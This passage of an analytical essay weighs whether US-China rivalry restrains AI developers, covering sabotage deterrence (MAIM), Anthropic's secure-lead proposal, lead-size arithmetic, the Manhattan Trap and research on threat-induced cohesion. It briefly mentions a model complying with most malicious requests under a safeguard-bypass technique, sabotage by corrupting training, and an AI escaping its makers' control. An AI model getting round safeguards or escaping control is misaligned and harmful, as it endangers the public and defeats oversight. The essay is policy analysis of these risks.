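The Cold War also made some abuses easier. Dudziak notes that during the same years, congressional committees were hunting for communists in many areas of American life and the Supreme Court was upholding loyalty oath requirements. Segregationists used the rivalry too, claiming that racial equality would produce the discord Moscow wanted and that civil rights activists had communist connections. Fear of the Soviet Union helped the campaign against segregation, but it also gave opponents a way to discredit the campaigners. It is hard to say which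 effect was greater, and Dudziak's evidence about one case is not enough to settle it.

An AI company's conduct would be harder to publicise than segregation, which any foreign visitor could observe. Chinese officials could accuse an American laboratory of helping the US government spy on dissidents, but outsiders might dismiss the claim as propaganda unless a journalist, an employee or an independent evaluator could confirm it. Exposure by a rival therefore works best in a country where people already have some freedom to speak and investigate.

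### Threatening to stop a bid for dominance

A rival may also be able to stop a dangerous project before it succeeds. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the United States and China can already do this to each other. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Suppose the United States starts a crash programme to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at almost every intellectual task. If the country succeeds and keeps control of the AI, it may be able to dominate China. If it loses control, the AI may threaten everyone, including China. Both outcomes endanger China's survival, so China has a reason to sabotage the programme. If the United States expects sabotage, it has less reason to start.

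Unlike the other two forms of restraint, rivalry restrains both kinds of misconduct, domination and carelessness. A rival fears a developer's carelessness too, because it would also suffer from an accident.

A state trying to sabotage a rival's AI project could begin by spying on the laboratory's staff and messages. It could then bribe insiders or send hackers to secretly corrupt the training of a model. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think the developer would struggle to protect itself. Building a large data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could interfere during construction.

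They do not expect this balance to last unless governments work to maintain it. They want each government to explain in advance how it would respond to different provocations, put data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. They also want governments to agree not to fortify their data centres, following the model of the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other.

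### Why AI deterrence differs from nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation. Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* expresses this in a formula. Let V be the value of winning, π the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D the destruction the attacker suffers if the strike fails, and I the loss the attacker takes upfront, whatever the outcome. Striking first is worthwhile only if πV is greater than (1 − π)D + I.

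If D is 100 and I is 1, any prize worth more than about 12 justifies a first strike that has a 90% chance of success. If the chance is only 10%, the prize must be worth more than 910. An arsenal that can survive an attack therefore makes aggression much less attractive. Tan sees no equivalent in a race to AGI, because a winner that controlled its AI would be so powerful that the loser could not retaliate.

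Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that mutual sabotage does not depend on retaliation. The rival acts before the project is complete, as the United States has done against Iran's nuclear programme. This answers Tan's point, but it requires the rival to recognise the danger in time, whereas a country that relies on nuclear retaliation can wait until the missiles are in the air.

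#### Can the rival see what is happening?

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that a government can tell when a rival is building a dangerous system. A developer could hide a data centre or spread its work across several, and a foreign government that found the system might not understand how dangerous it was. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that the proposal to deter rivals by threatening sabotage underestimates this difficulty. MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that developers themselves often cannot predict what their next model will be able to do. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that threats of sabotage will persuade governments to accept inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a government needs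 the information from inspections to know when to carry out its threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that large data centres are hard to hide and that most laboratories have poor security. They also expect the most dangerous phase to last months or years, which would leave time to act, whereas one critic thinks it might last only days or weeks. Their point about data centres is convincing but limited. A satellite can find a large building and measure its heat, but spies would have to find out what the computers inside were doing.

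#### Where is the line?

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a red line at what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does expert-level AI research, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year.

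But a country could approach this line gradually. Each new model might do a little more of the research, and no single step would seem worth a war. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of such a feedback loop may already be visible in the work AI coding agents do for AI engineers. MIRI also asks why governments have so far done little beyond restricting exports if the logic of sabotage is so compelling.

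Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without an exact line. The United States has never specified how damaging a cyberattack on its infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no country has taken down the US power grid. They add that a minor act of sabotage can show a rival that it has gone too far. But it is harder to decide when to respond to a laboratory that automates 80% of its research this year and 85% the next than to a nationwide blackout, which is unmistakable.

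#### Would sabotage stop the project or start a war?

MIRI expects sabotage mainly to delay AI development. Developers can restore an earlier copy of a damaged model or move their work elsewhere. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the strategy exercises MIRI describes, the two countries often sabotage each other and both continue more slowly.

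If a delay is the worst a developer has to fear, it may keep going. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make a similar objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argue that a state loses its programme if it stops voluntarily, just as it would if a rival destroyed it. The rival may therefore have to threaten something worse to deter a determined government, which would increase the danger of war. Fear of war could then deter the rival from carrying out the sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

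Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence would create these dangers anyway. In their view, clear warnings and limited early responses would make war less likely than a secret race in which each side guessed at the other's progress. They also argue that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project, because a developer that expects attacks has to spend money on defence and may avoid the methods most likely to provoke them. This is a reasonable defence of the proposal, but a more modest claim than the original one that no power would dare to seek a monopoly.

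In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates how likely the whole sequence is. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would carry out enough sabotage to delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25%. The figures are his personal judgements, but they show that the whole sequence can be unlikely even when each step is more likely than not.

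Some analysts would rather make sabotage less useful. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favours mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to make the AI industry more resilient. Their approach conflicts with the strategy of Hendrycks and colleagues, which depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable. A better-protected industry would reduce the fear of a surprise attack but make a bid for dominance harder to stop.

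### Does near equality help rivals agree?

African Futures and Innovation suggests that the rivalry could lead to agreement. It puts the American lead at seven months, or a 2.7% difference in model performance, and treats this as rough equality. The article argues that no worldwide rules for AI will work without both countries, and that neither is likely to accept limits while the other is far ahead. It compares AI with nuclear weapons, which a country has used only when no other country had them. Once the Soviet Union could threaten comparable destruction, it and the United States avoided nuclear war and eventually cooperated to limit the spread of the weapons.

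The history fits this argument only loosely. The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 until 1949, but it did not use them again after attacking Japan. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the Soviet arsenal was still far smaller than the American one. A rival may therefore need only enough strength to deter an attack, much as Nasica supposedly valued Carthage as a rival even though it was weaker than Rome. The later nuclear agreements do support the claim that enemies can cooperate when both are vulnerable, although those agreements came after years of dangerous confrontation.

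The article also proposes ending the release of the most capable open-weight models, because terrorists could adapt them and no owner could switch them off. This would remove a danger, but also one of the main alternatives to American companies. If Washington and Beijing jointly controlled access to advanced AI, other countries might be safer from accidents but less able to refuse the two powers' terms.

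### What reaches inside a laboratory

Competition for customers puts direct pressure on an AI company, but customers seldom know how carefully it tests its models or whether its executives are misusing them internally.

If somebody reveals those decisions, a foreign government can publicize them and embarrass the US government, which still has to decide whether to act against the company. In *Brown*, too, Soviet criticism put pressure on the federal government, although local authorities ran the schools.

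Deterrence works on governments. Sabotage would damage a laboratory's computers, and fear of it might lead the laboratory to improve its security, but the state decides whether to hold back. Delaney notes that private companies make many of the key decisions about AI in the United States, and MIRI warns that a government might let them continue for fear of losing its chance to win. Even if Beijing deterred the president, the president would still need the authority to make a company stop. And if the company helped the president to watch and silence Americans without threatening China, Beijing would have little reason to attack the company's data centres.

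## The case for winning a secure lead first

If close competition makes developers careless, one remedy is to widen the gap between them. In the 2013 race model, a wider gap lets the leader take more precautions. A laboratory a year ahead, for example, can spare two months for testing. Supporters of this view accept much of the case against racing and conclude that democracies should first get well ahead of China, then use part of the lead for safety.

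### Anthropic's two scenarios

The fullest statement of this view is a paper Anthropic published in May 2026. Anthropic's first concern is what the Chinese Communist Party would do with the world's best AI. Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring to control the population of Xinjiang, and China sells such technology to other authoritarian governments. Better AI would make this kind of control cheaper and more thorough.

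In April 2026, selected partners received Mythos Preview, a model that is good at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic also argues in the paper that if a Chinese laboratory had been the first to build an equally capable model, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it in cyberattacks to get further into American infrastructure.

Besides abuse of power, the paper also covers the risk of carelessness, which applies to both countries. If Chinese laboratories are level with American ones or just behind, companies on both sides will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. Anthropic adds that Chinese laboratories already take fewer precautions. In 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. When a US government centre used a common technique for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model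 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Those figures are old for this industry, though Anthropic cites a similar finding from April 2026 about a Moonshot model.

The paper describes two versions of 2028. In the good one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so a capability that appears in the United States in 2028 does not reach China until 2029 or 2030. In the bad one, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and cheap Chinese AI has spread through much of the world.

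To reach the good version, Anthropic wants the US government to stop chip smuggling, end Chinese firms' use of restricted American chips in foreign data centres, and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. It also wants to stop Chinese laboratories from distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. Anthropic says these laboratories collect the outputs through thousands of fraudulent accounts with American services. Congress could make clear that this is illegal, and the government could make it easier for American laboratories to share what they know about it. The paper also favours promoting American AI abroad.

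Anthropic expects a secure lead to give the United States more influence over China, as well as relieve the pressure to rush. It thinks safety talks are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead, whereas African Futures and Innovation expects the two countries to agree only if they are nearly equal.

The paper leaves open how the lead would be used. In its good scenario the American lead is still growing in 2028, and the "breathing room" it provides is for setting rules and norms. Anthropic does not say how many months of the lead laboratories would give up for testing, or what would stop an American competitor from overtaking a careful laboratory during those months.

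### How large the lead is

Estimates of the current gap range from about two months to nine, partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmark scores into one index of capability and compares when American and Chinese models reached the same level. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China* (2026), published in November, Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months.

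Comparisons of open-weight models with closed ones give smaller figures. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Raschka takes an open model's score and looks for the first public proprietary model that matched it. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the matching proprietary model was 64 days old. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared in the 29 days between. A lag measured on the day of a Chinese release will therefore look shorter than one measured just before the next release. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which none of these methods can detect.

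Other estimates give the gap as a percentage. In April 2026, Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reported a 2.7% performance gap from Stanford University's annual AI Index, the same figure that African Futures and Innovation uses. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. Converting these percentages into months requires knowing how fast scores are rising. The size of the gap also depends on the test, and Cloutier and colleagues warn against using one set of benchmarks for all periods, since each benchmark reflects what its designers wanted to measure at the time.

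Sources also disagree about whether the gap is narrowing or widening. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes a gap that shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening its chip controls. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) concluded that China could close a gap quickly even if American laboratories pulled ahead again. By late November, however, Ahmed (2026) was reporting in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. On almost any of these figures, the present gap is closer to Anthropic's bad scenario than to its good one, so the policy would have to create a secure lead rather than defend an existing one.

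The United States is much further ahead in computing power. Parrack estimates its advantage at nine to one, Wang at about seven to one, and Astral Codex Ten at ten to one. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei, the leading Chinese chipmaker, would produce 4% as much computing power as the American firm Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

National chip totals can mislead, however. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that China needs only enough chips to keep one laboratory at the frontier. It judged that China had enough to match a leading American training run on about 100,000 chips, and possibly to keep pace as American laboratories moved to clusters of 300,000 to 500,000. If current trends continue, a single frontier model will require millions of chips by 2030.

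### What a lead can buy

Suppose the United States is eight months ahead, meaning that China, at its normal speed, would need eight months to reach the present American level. If the United States slows to half China's speed, the gap shrinks by half a month each month, and China draws level after 16 months. In that time the United States makes progress that would have taken eight months at China's speed, so it gains eight months for safety work.

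A different pace gives the same gain. Call the lead L months and the leader's new speed s, as a fraction of the rival's.

1. The gap closes at a rate of 1 − s, so the rival draws level after L/(1 − s) months.
2. During that time the leader makes s × L/(1 − s) months' worth of progress.
3. The time gained is the difference, L/(1 − s) − sL/(1 − s), which equals L.

At three quarters of the rival's speed, the leader takes 32 months to make 24 months' progress, which gives it eight extra months. If it stops completely, it gains the same eight months but makes no progress during them. Slowing down gently therefore gives the leader no more extra time than stopping, though it can choose when to use that time and might prefer to save it for the most dangerous systems.

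Using up the whole lead also brings back the close race it was supposed to prevent. A government that had an eight-month lead and wanted to keep four months in reserve could use only the other four.

Visible delays also differ in how much they slow development. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that postponing a training run by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

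### If the rival learns by copying

The calculation assumes that China's speed does not depend on America's. In the post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer challenge this assumption. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models in research. They argue that the gap that matters for safety policy is the one that would exist if the United States slowed down. In *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), members of the AI Futures Project expect a slowdown by American companies to slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and fewer new methods to steal.

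Suppose half of China's normal speed comes from copying, and that half is proportional to American speed. If the United States slows to half speed, China slows to three quarters. The gap closes by a quarter of a month each month, so the eight-month lead lasts 32 months. The United States makes 16 months' progress in that time, so it gains 16 months. In general, if a share k of the rival's speed comes from copying, a lead of L months gains the leader L/(1 − k) months, again regardless of the leader's pace.

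| Leader's speed, compared with the rival's normal speed | Independent rival: months until level | Independent rival: months gained | Half from copying: months until level | Half from copying: months gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Half | 16 | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| Three quarters | 32 | 8 | 64 | 16 |

Nobody knows how much of a trailing laboratory's progress comes from copying the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how a laboratory with a tenth of the computing power could stay close to them. It might invent better methods, but richer laboratories can run more experiments and pay higher salaries. Imitating the leaders' ideas helps, though a new training run may take three months even if the laboratory knows exactly what to do. Distillation probably helps most. The essay's guess is that it can reduce the computing power needed several times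 over, but not tenfold. Imitation and distillation mainly help a laboratory catch up, so a rival that depended on them entirely could not overtake a leader that slowed down.

The effect of an American slowdown would also take time to appear, because Chinese laboratories could keep learning from models that American companies had already released. Prominent American developers, in turn, are building products on Chinese open models, as Hsiao (2026) reported in July in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*.

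Anthropic would rather stop the copying than rely on it. In the example, if the United States blocked all copying, China would move at half speed whatever American laboratories did. The American laboratories could then slow to half speed too and keep their eight-month lead indefinitely. If they slowed to half speed while copying continued, China would catch up after 32 months. Blocking copying is therefore better for the leader unless the leader means to stop completely, in which case the lead lasts 16 months either way.

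Parrack also questions the assumption that the two countries would naturally move at the same speed. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. Such a laboratory could slow to the Chinese speed without reducing its lead. A year's work at full speed would then take almost 23 months, giving the laboratory nearly 11 extra months.

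But if American research were almost twice as fast, the lead should have been growing. Epoch AI saw no great change in it as of April, and Asia Society thinks it has shrunk. If copying explains this, an American slowdown would reduce the lead by less than simple arithmetic suggests. If extra chips speed up research less than Parrack thinks, the lead may be only a few months, with no large advantage in research speed to sustain it. Parrack himself calls the lead "functionally illusory" if China can take much of it overnight by stealing a model, and one of his reasons for slowing down is to give laboratories time to improve their security.

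### Too few months for the work

Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, raises a more basic objection in his December 2026 response to Amodei's second essay on pacing. He argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. He doubts that researchers, even with AI helping them, are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe. All current estimates of the American lead are far shorter than the many years he thinks are needed.

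Copying would have to account for most of China's progress for the lead to last long enough. If safety work needed five extra years, an eight-month lead would be enough only if 87% of China's progress came from copying. With the 24-month lead at the top of Anthropic's range, the share would still have to be 60%.

Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks an authoritarian state must not build powerful AI first. His objection has some weight, because if China kept advancing independently, a complete pause would use up an eight-month lead in eight months, and American negotiators would have no longer than that to get a deal.

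The two positions are closer if negotiations fail. In that case Lifland wants the United States to resume development, go as slowly as it can without losing to China, and look for ways to slow China down. This strategy also involves using up a lead to go slower, so it would work better with a larger lead. The two sides mostly disagree about how long safety work will take, which nobody can yet estimate well, and about whether to seek an agreement before or after getting further ahead.

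### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the beliefs that make a race to superintelligence seem necessary also make it unwise. The title refers to proposals for an American AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. These proposals assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even nuclear deterrence, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. The paper accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument and draws three consequences from them.

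The first is a danger of war. As Hendrycks and colleagues also argue, if China expected to be left defenceless, it would have reason to attack the American project before it succeeded. China might hold back because it did not see the danger, but then it would not be racing either. It might hold back because it did not know how far the project had got, but a project that size would be hard to hide. Or it might hold back because it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no time to spare for safety. This is a serious problem for the secure-lead view, because a larger lead takes away China's hope of winning and so gives it more reason to attack.

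The second danger is losing control of the AI. For one country to gain a decisive advantage before others could respond, AI would probably have to improve very suddenly. Methods for controlling one generation of systems might then fail on the next, with little time to invent new ones. An AI that could defeat a great power's armed forces would also be a mortal threat to its makers if it escaped their control. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances.

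The third danger is abuse of power at home. The few people in charge of a superintelligence would have the same advantage over other Americans that their country had over China, which would make a coup much easier. A secret, hurried project would also leave voters and legislators little chance to set limits on it.

Katzke and Futerman do not think these dangers always outweigh the reasons to race. In one of their examples, the United States is 90% confident that it could control a superintelligence. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese domination. A government that considered those outcomes equally bad would accept a 10% risk of losing control. An agreement that brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10% could therefore change the decision.

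They call this a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it believes the other will. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. If a country thinks the other will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is more than one ninth, about 11%, so inspections would not have to be perfect.

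The result depends on the low value of 2 given to racing alone. A government that valued racing alone at 12 would always do better by racing, however much it trusted the other side. Those who want to race usually think the United States could control its AI and would use it well, so they would reject a value as low as 2.

Supporters of winning a secure lead first also doubt that inspections would work. Katzke and Futerman reply, as Hendrycks and Khoja do, that large data centres are hard to hide, and add that inspectors could examine them without learning much about a country's ordinary civilian or military AI. They concede that inspection would be harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or use far fewer chips.

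Anthropic can fairly reply that a lead in AI need not mean a crash programme to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman also distinguish such a programme from a general technological advantage. But Anthropic writes in its paper that "overwhelming" American superiority in AI would deter aggression, and more of the trap argument applies as that superiority approaches a decisive military advantage.

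### What the winner would do

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asks supporters of a race what the United States would do if it built AI that could do most human work a year before China. In this scenario, China sees that such AI is possible, declares a national emergency and starts to catch up. The United States could use the year to hack Chinese AI projects, seek a worldwide ban and enforce it with air strikes, or share the technology in return for concessions. It could also simply enjoy a year of rapid economic growth. Gwern suspects that governments would choose whatever was easiest and that the lead would run out with nothing settled, as the American nuclear monopoly did after four years.

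Anthropic's paper offers a partial answer, which is that the United States would use its lead to repair weaknesses in its software, win allies and customers, and set international rules. The software repairs might last. With help from Mythos Preview, the makers of Firefox fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025, and those fixes will still be useful when Chinese models have the same abilities. The alliances and rules are less certain to last, because other countries could reconsider them once China offered something as good. Anthropic expects the lead to sustain itself by attracting partners and talented researchers, but those advantages have not stopped Chinese laboratories from staying within months of American ones.

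Safety research done during the lead could also remain useful after it ends. If American laboratories used the time to learn how to control very capable systems, they could teach the methods to Chinese laboratories, and they would have a reason to, because an accident in China would endanger Americans too. The two governments would then have to decide which methods were safe to share, because a technique that makes an AI follow its developer's instructions more reliably also makes it more useful for surveillance and war.

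## Whether an outside threat unites those who face it

Sallust thought that fear of Carthage had kept Romans from turning on one another. Social scientists still study this tendency of groups to unite against an outside enemy, which they call threat-induced cohesion. It is often used to explain American politics. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Does America Need an Enemy?* (2016) calls the lack of a foreign threat a big but largely ignored cause of discord in the United States. A review by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) describes scholars who see most of American history this way. They argue that threats in the late eighteenth century created the nation, that safety in the early nineteenth let its divisions grow into civil war, and that periods of danger and division have alternated since.

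If an outside threat unites those who face it, the end of the rivalry with China would remove a source of unity among Americans. That would matter for AI because people who trust each other find it easier to agree on precautions and, perhaps, to stand up to a leader who abuses power. But the threat may not unite people, and even if it does, they may still not agree on precautions or resist such a leader.

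### The conditions attached to the theory

The German sociologist Georg Simmel gave the theory its classic form in a 1908 essay on conflict. He argued that a group at peace can put up with members who disagree or hardly deal with one another, but that war forces them either to come to terms or to drive each other out. Simmel also thought that complete victory could be bad for a group, because the effort of fighting was part of what held it together.

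In *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956), the American sociologist Lewis Coser turned Simmel's remarks into a set of propositions and gave two conditions for an outside conflict to unite a group. The group must already have some solidarity, and its members must believe that the enemy threatens all of them. Otherwise the conflict can produce apathy or break the group up. Coser pointed to the Great Depression, when hardship brought close families closer but tended to break up those that had little solidarity beforehand.

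In 1976 the political scientist Arthur Stein reviewed findings from several disciplines and concluded that outside conflict increases cohesion, but only under conditions like Coser's and a few more. Members must believe that acting together can help against the threat, and the group needs leaders with enough authority to keep it together.

A besieged town might meet all these conditions if its people already get along, the attackers threaten every household, and there is a wall to defend. If the attackers promise to spare whoever opens the gate, the siege could split the town instead.

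The conditions make the theory more believable but harder to refute. When a threat fails to unite a group, a defender of the theory can always say the group had too little solidarity to begin with. A useful test has to compare people who face more threat with similar people who face less.

### Crises, Congress and opinion polls

The Cold War alone cannot show whether an outside threat unites those who face it. American parties have grown further apart since the Soviet Union collapsed, but over the same decades the southern states moved to the Republicans, Congress changed its rules in ways that rewarded party discipline, and the news media fragmented. In 2021 the political scientist Rachel Myrick tried to avoid this problem by studying individual crises instead of whole eras.

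Myrick first studied what members of Congress said about foreign adversaries between 1873 and 2017. Votes were too rare to be much use. Between 2000 and 2015, for example, Congress held only 18 recorded votes on North Korea, but its members made 4,468 speeches that discussed the country. She therefore used a computer program to predict each speaker's party from the words of the speech. The more often the program is right, the more differently the two parties talk about a country, and if it does no better than a coin toss, they talk about it in the same way.

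Her data covered 30 countries and 71 crises. Parties did not reliably talk about a country in more similar terms during a crisis with it. The differences were between 0.04 and 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much the scores normally vary), and most were too small to distinguish from chance. The results were similar for crises that involved the Soviet Union or led to violence. Parties' language did tend to be more similar during crises before 1940, but this is based on only a handful of cases. Since then, their language in a crisis has mostly reflected how divided they already were.

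Myrick then studied public opinion using 1,457 Gallup polls from 1953 to 2012. In each poll, she compared how supporters of the president's party and supporters of the other party rated him. During a crisis, this gap narrowed by 0.15 to 0.25 standard deviations. By the next poll, usually a week or two later, half of the effect had gone and the rest was no longer statistically significant. The effect lasted somewhat longer when the crisis led to military violence. Election years widened the gap by two to four times as much as crises narrowed it.

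These results are evidence against the idea that each new alarm brings Americans together for long. They are weaker evidence about the effect of a permanent rival. The Soviet Union was still a rival in a quiet month of 1960, so comparing that month with a crisis shows how extra alarm affects a country that already has an enemy, not what the country would have been like without one.

### What a reminder of the enemy does

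Experiments can at least vary how much people think about a rival. In June 2019 Myrick surveyed 2,500 American adults, four fifths of whom first read a short report on Chinese military growth, spying and cyberattacks. Half of these readers were told that the report came from non-partisan experts, and half that it came from the Trump administration.

There was a gap between Republicans and Democrats in how threatening they found China. Among people who read a warning about China from experts, this gap was a third as large as among people who read nothing. When the same warning came from the Trump administration, the gap was twice as large as among people who read nothing, because Republicans became more alarmed and Democrats did not. With either source, the difference between people's ratings of their own party and the other party shrank by only one to three points on a 100-point scale, which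 could easily be chance.

Yeung and Xu, in *Do External Threats Increase Bipartisanship in the United States?*, adapted this experiment in September 2023 and added a version in which the warning came from the Biden administration. Their analysis covers 3,335 Democrats and Republicans. This time it hardly mattered who gave the warning. Supporters of both parties became somewhat keener on military spending, subsidies for strategic industries, less trade, and limits on scientific exchange with China. The changes were small, ranging among Republicans from 0.05 to 0.31 points on a five-point scale after adjustment for personal characteristics. Yeung and Xu think the source mattered less than in 2019 because both parties had since come to agree that China was a threat.

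They also measured hostility between the parties through overall ratings, trust, opinions of the other side's character, and how people would feel about having the other party's supporters as friends, neighbours or in-laws. None of the four measurably improved. Democrats and Republicans can therefore agree about China without liking each other more. In AI policy, the two parties might both vote for tighter chip controls and still be just as unable to pass a law on testing.

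*Us And Them* (Schwartz and Tierney, 2025) found that a vivid account of the danger from China did not reduce the hostility by itself, but it did when people also learned that leaders of both parties agreed about the danger. This fits Stein's emphasis on leadership. It also makes the foreign threat a weaker explanation of unity, since politicians have to agree before the public comes together.

In an experiment reported in *Does External Threat Bring the Nation Together?*, Sambanis and Lee (2025) found that threat strengthened Americans' national identity, but mostly in the form of hostility to foreigners rather than fondness for other Americans. Threat did not generally weaken people's attachment to their party, as long as they saw no conflict between the party and the nation.

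#### Two experiments that point in opposite directions

The most favourable result comes from *Do External Threats Reduce Affective Polarization?* (Kaiser and Seier, 2023), which reports an experiment with 1,403 Americans about three months after Russia invaded Ukraine. Some participants read about the invasion as a threat to the United States, some read about the parties' disagreement over it, and a control group read about raindrops on car windscreens. The control group rated their own party 51.4 degrees warmer than the other on a 100-degree scale. Among those who read about the threat, the difference was 2.9 degrees smaller.

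That is a modest change, and the evidence for it is shaky. It was statistically significant only when Kaiser and Seier adjusted for political attitudes as well as demographics, and only because they had decided in advance to test for a fall rather than a change in either direction. Emphasising disagreement between the parties made no detectable difference.

Participants also played a game in which two players earned money only if they made the same choice. If both chose A, the first player got 35 cents and the second got 5. If both chose B, the first got 15 and the second got 35. A first player who chose B gave up some money for a larger joint total. First players in the control group chose B 40.3% of the time, and reading about the invasion raised that rate by about 6.5 percentage points. The increase was similar whichever party the other player belonged to. The threat seems to have made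 people more cooperative in general, without removing their preference for their own side.

Jahani, Gallagher and colleagues (2022), in *An Online experiment during the 2020 US–Iran crisis*, found that reading about a common enemy made Republicans less open to influence from Democrats. They asked 1,670 Democrats and Republicans what share of recent immigrants had been to college, offering more money for better answers. Each participant then saw another guess, about 50 percentage points away, which was attributed to a supporter of the other party but came from a computer program. Republicans who had first read an article about Russia, Iran and China conspiring against the United States moved less towards the "Democrat's" guess than Republicans who had read about prehistoric drawings. The article did not change how Democrats responded.

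In January 2020, while the experiment was running, American forces killed the Iranian general Qassim Suleimani, and many people feared a war. Republicans who took part after the killing were even less willing to learn from a Democrat, whatever they had read. People who sign up in January may differ from those who sign up in October, so this comparison is less reliable than the experiment itself. But the exit survey suggests an explanation, because the article about enemies made Republicans feel more American without making them feel any closer to Democrats. If each party doubts that the other is truly American, a threat to America won't necessarily put them on the same side, and Coser's first condition would have failed.

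All these experiments are weak tests in one respect, because their control groups had already heard of China or Russia. Yeung and Xu's report did not make readers significantly more likely to consider China a threat, and Kaiser and Seier's article raised the perceived threat from Russia by only 0.19 points on a five-point scale. A real rivalry, with years of news coverage and defence spending, could unite or divide people much more than a few paragraphs do.

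### Why a crisis and a long rivalry differ

Just before the terrorist attacks of September 2001, Gallup found that 51% of Americans approved of President George W. Bush. A few days later, 86% did. Political scientists call this a rally effect, a jump in support for a leader after a sudden danger. It did not last, and within two years, Myrick notes, the gap between the parties in approval of him was the widest Gallup had ever recorded.

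The competition over AI has gone on for years and may continue for many more. In *Domestic Political Consequences of International Rivalry*, Bak, Chávez and Rider (2020) studied lasting rivalries across many countries, including periods when the rivals were not fighting. They found that rivalry went with more domestic unrest, more challenges to the government and more government repression, though the pattern varied with the political system and how threatened people felt. If threats simply united people, countries with rivals should have been calmer at home.

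A rally and this kind of unrest can both happen in the same country. At the start of a crisis the government knows far more than its critics, and attacking it looks unpatriotic, so the opposition tends to keep quiet or offer support. Over the following months, people learn more about what happened and start to disagree about what to do. The costs of a long rivalry also build up. Bak and colleagues argue that a foreign threat gives a government's supporters and opponents different incentives. Someone who never liked the government may see ten years of high military spending as another reason to protest. The government, short of money and in a society now less tolerant of dissent, may respond with force.

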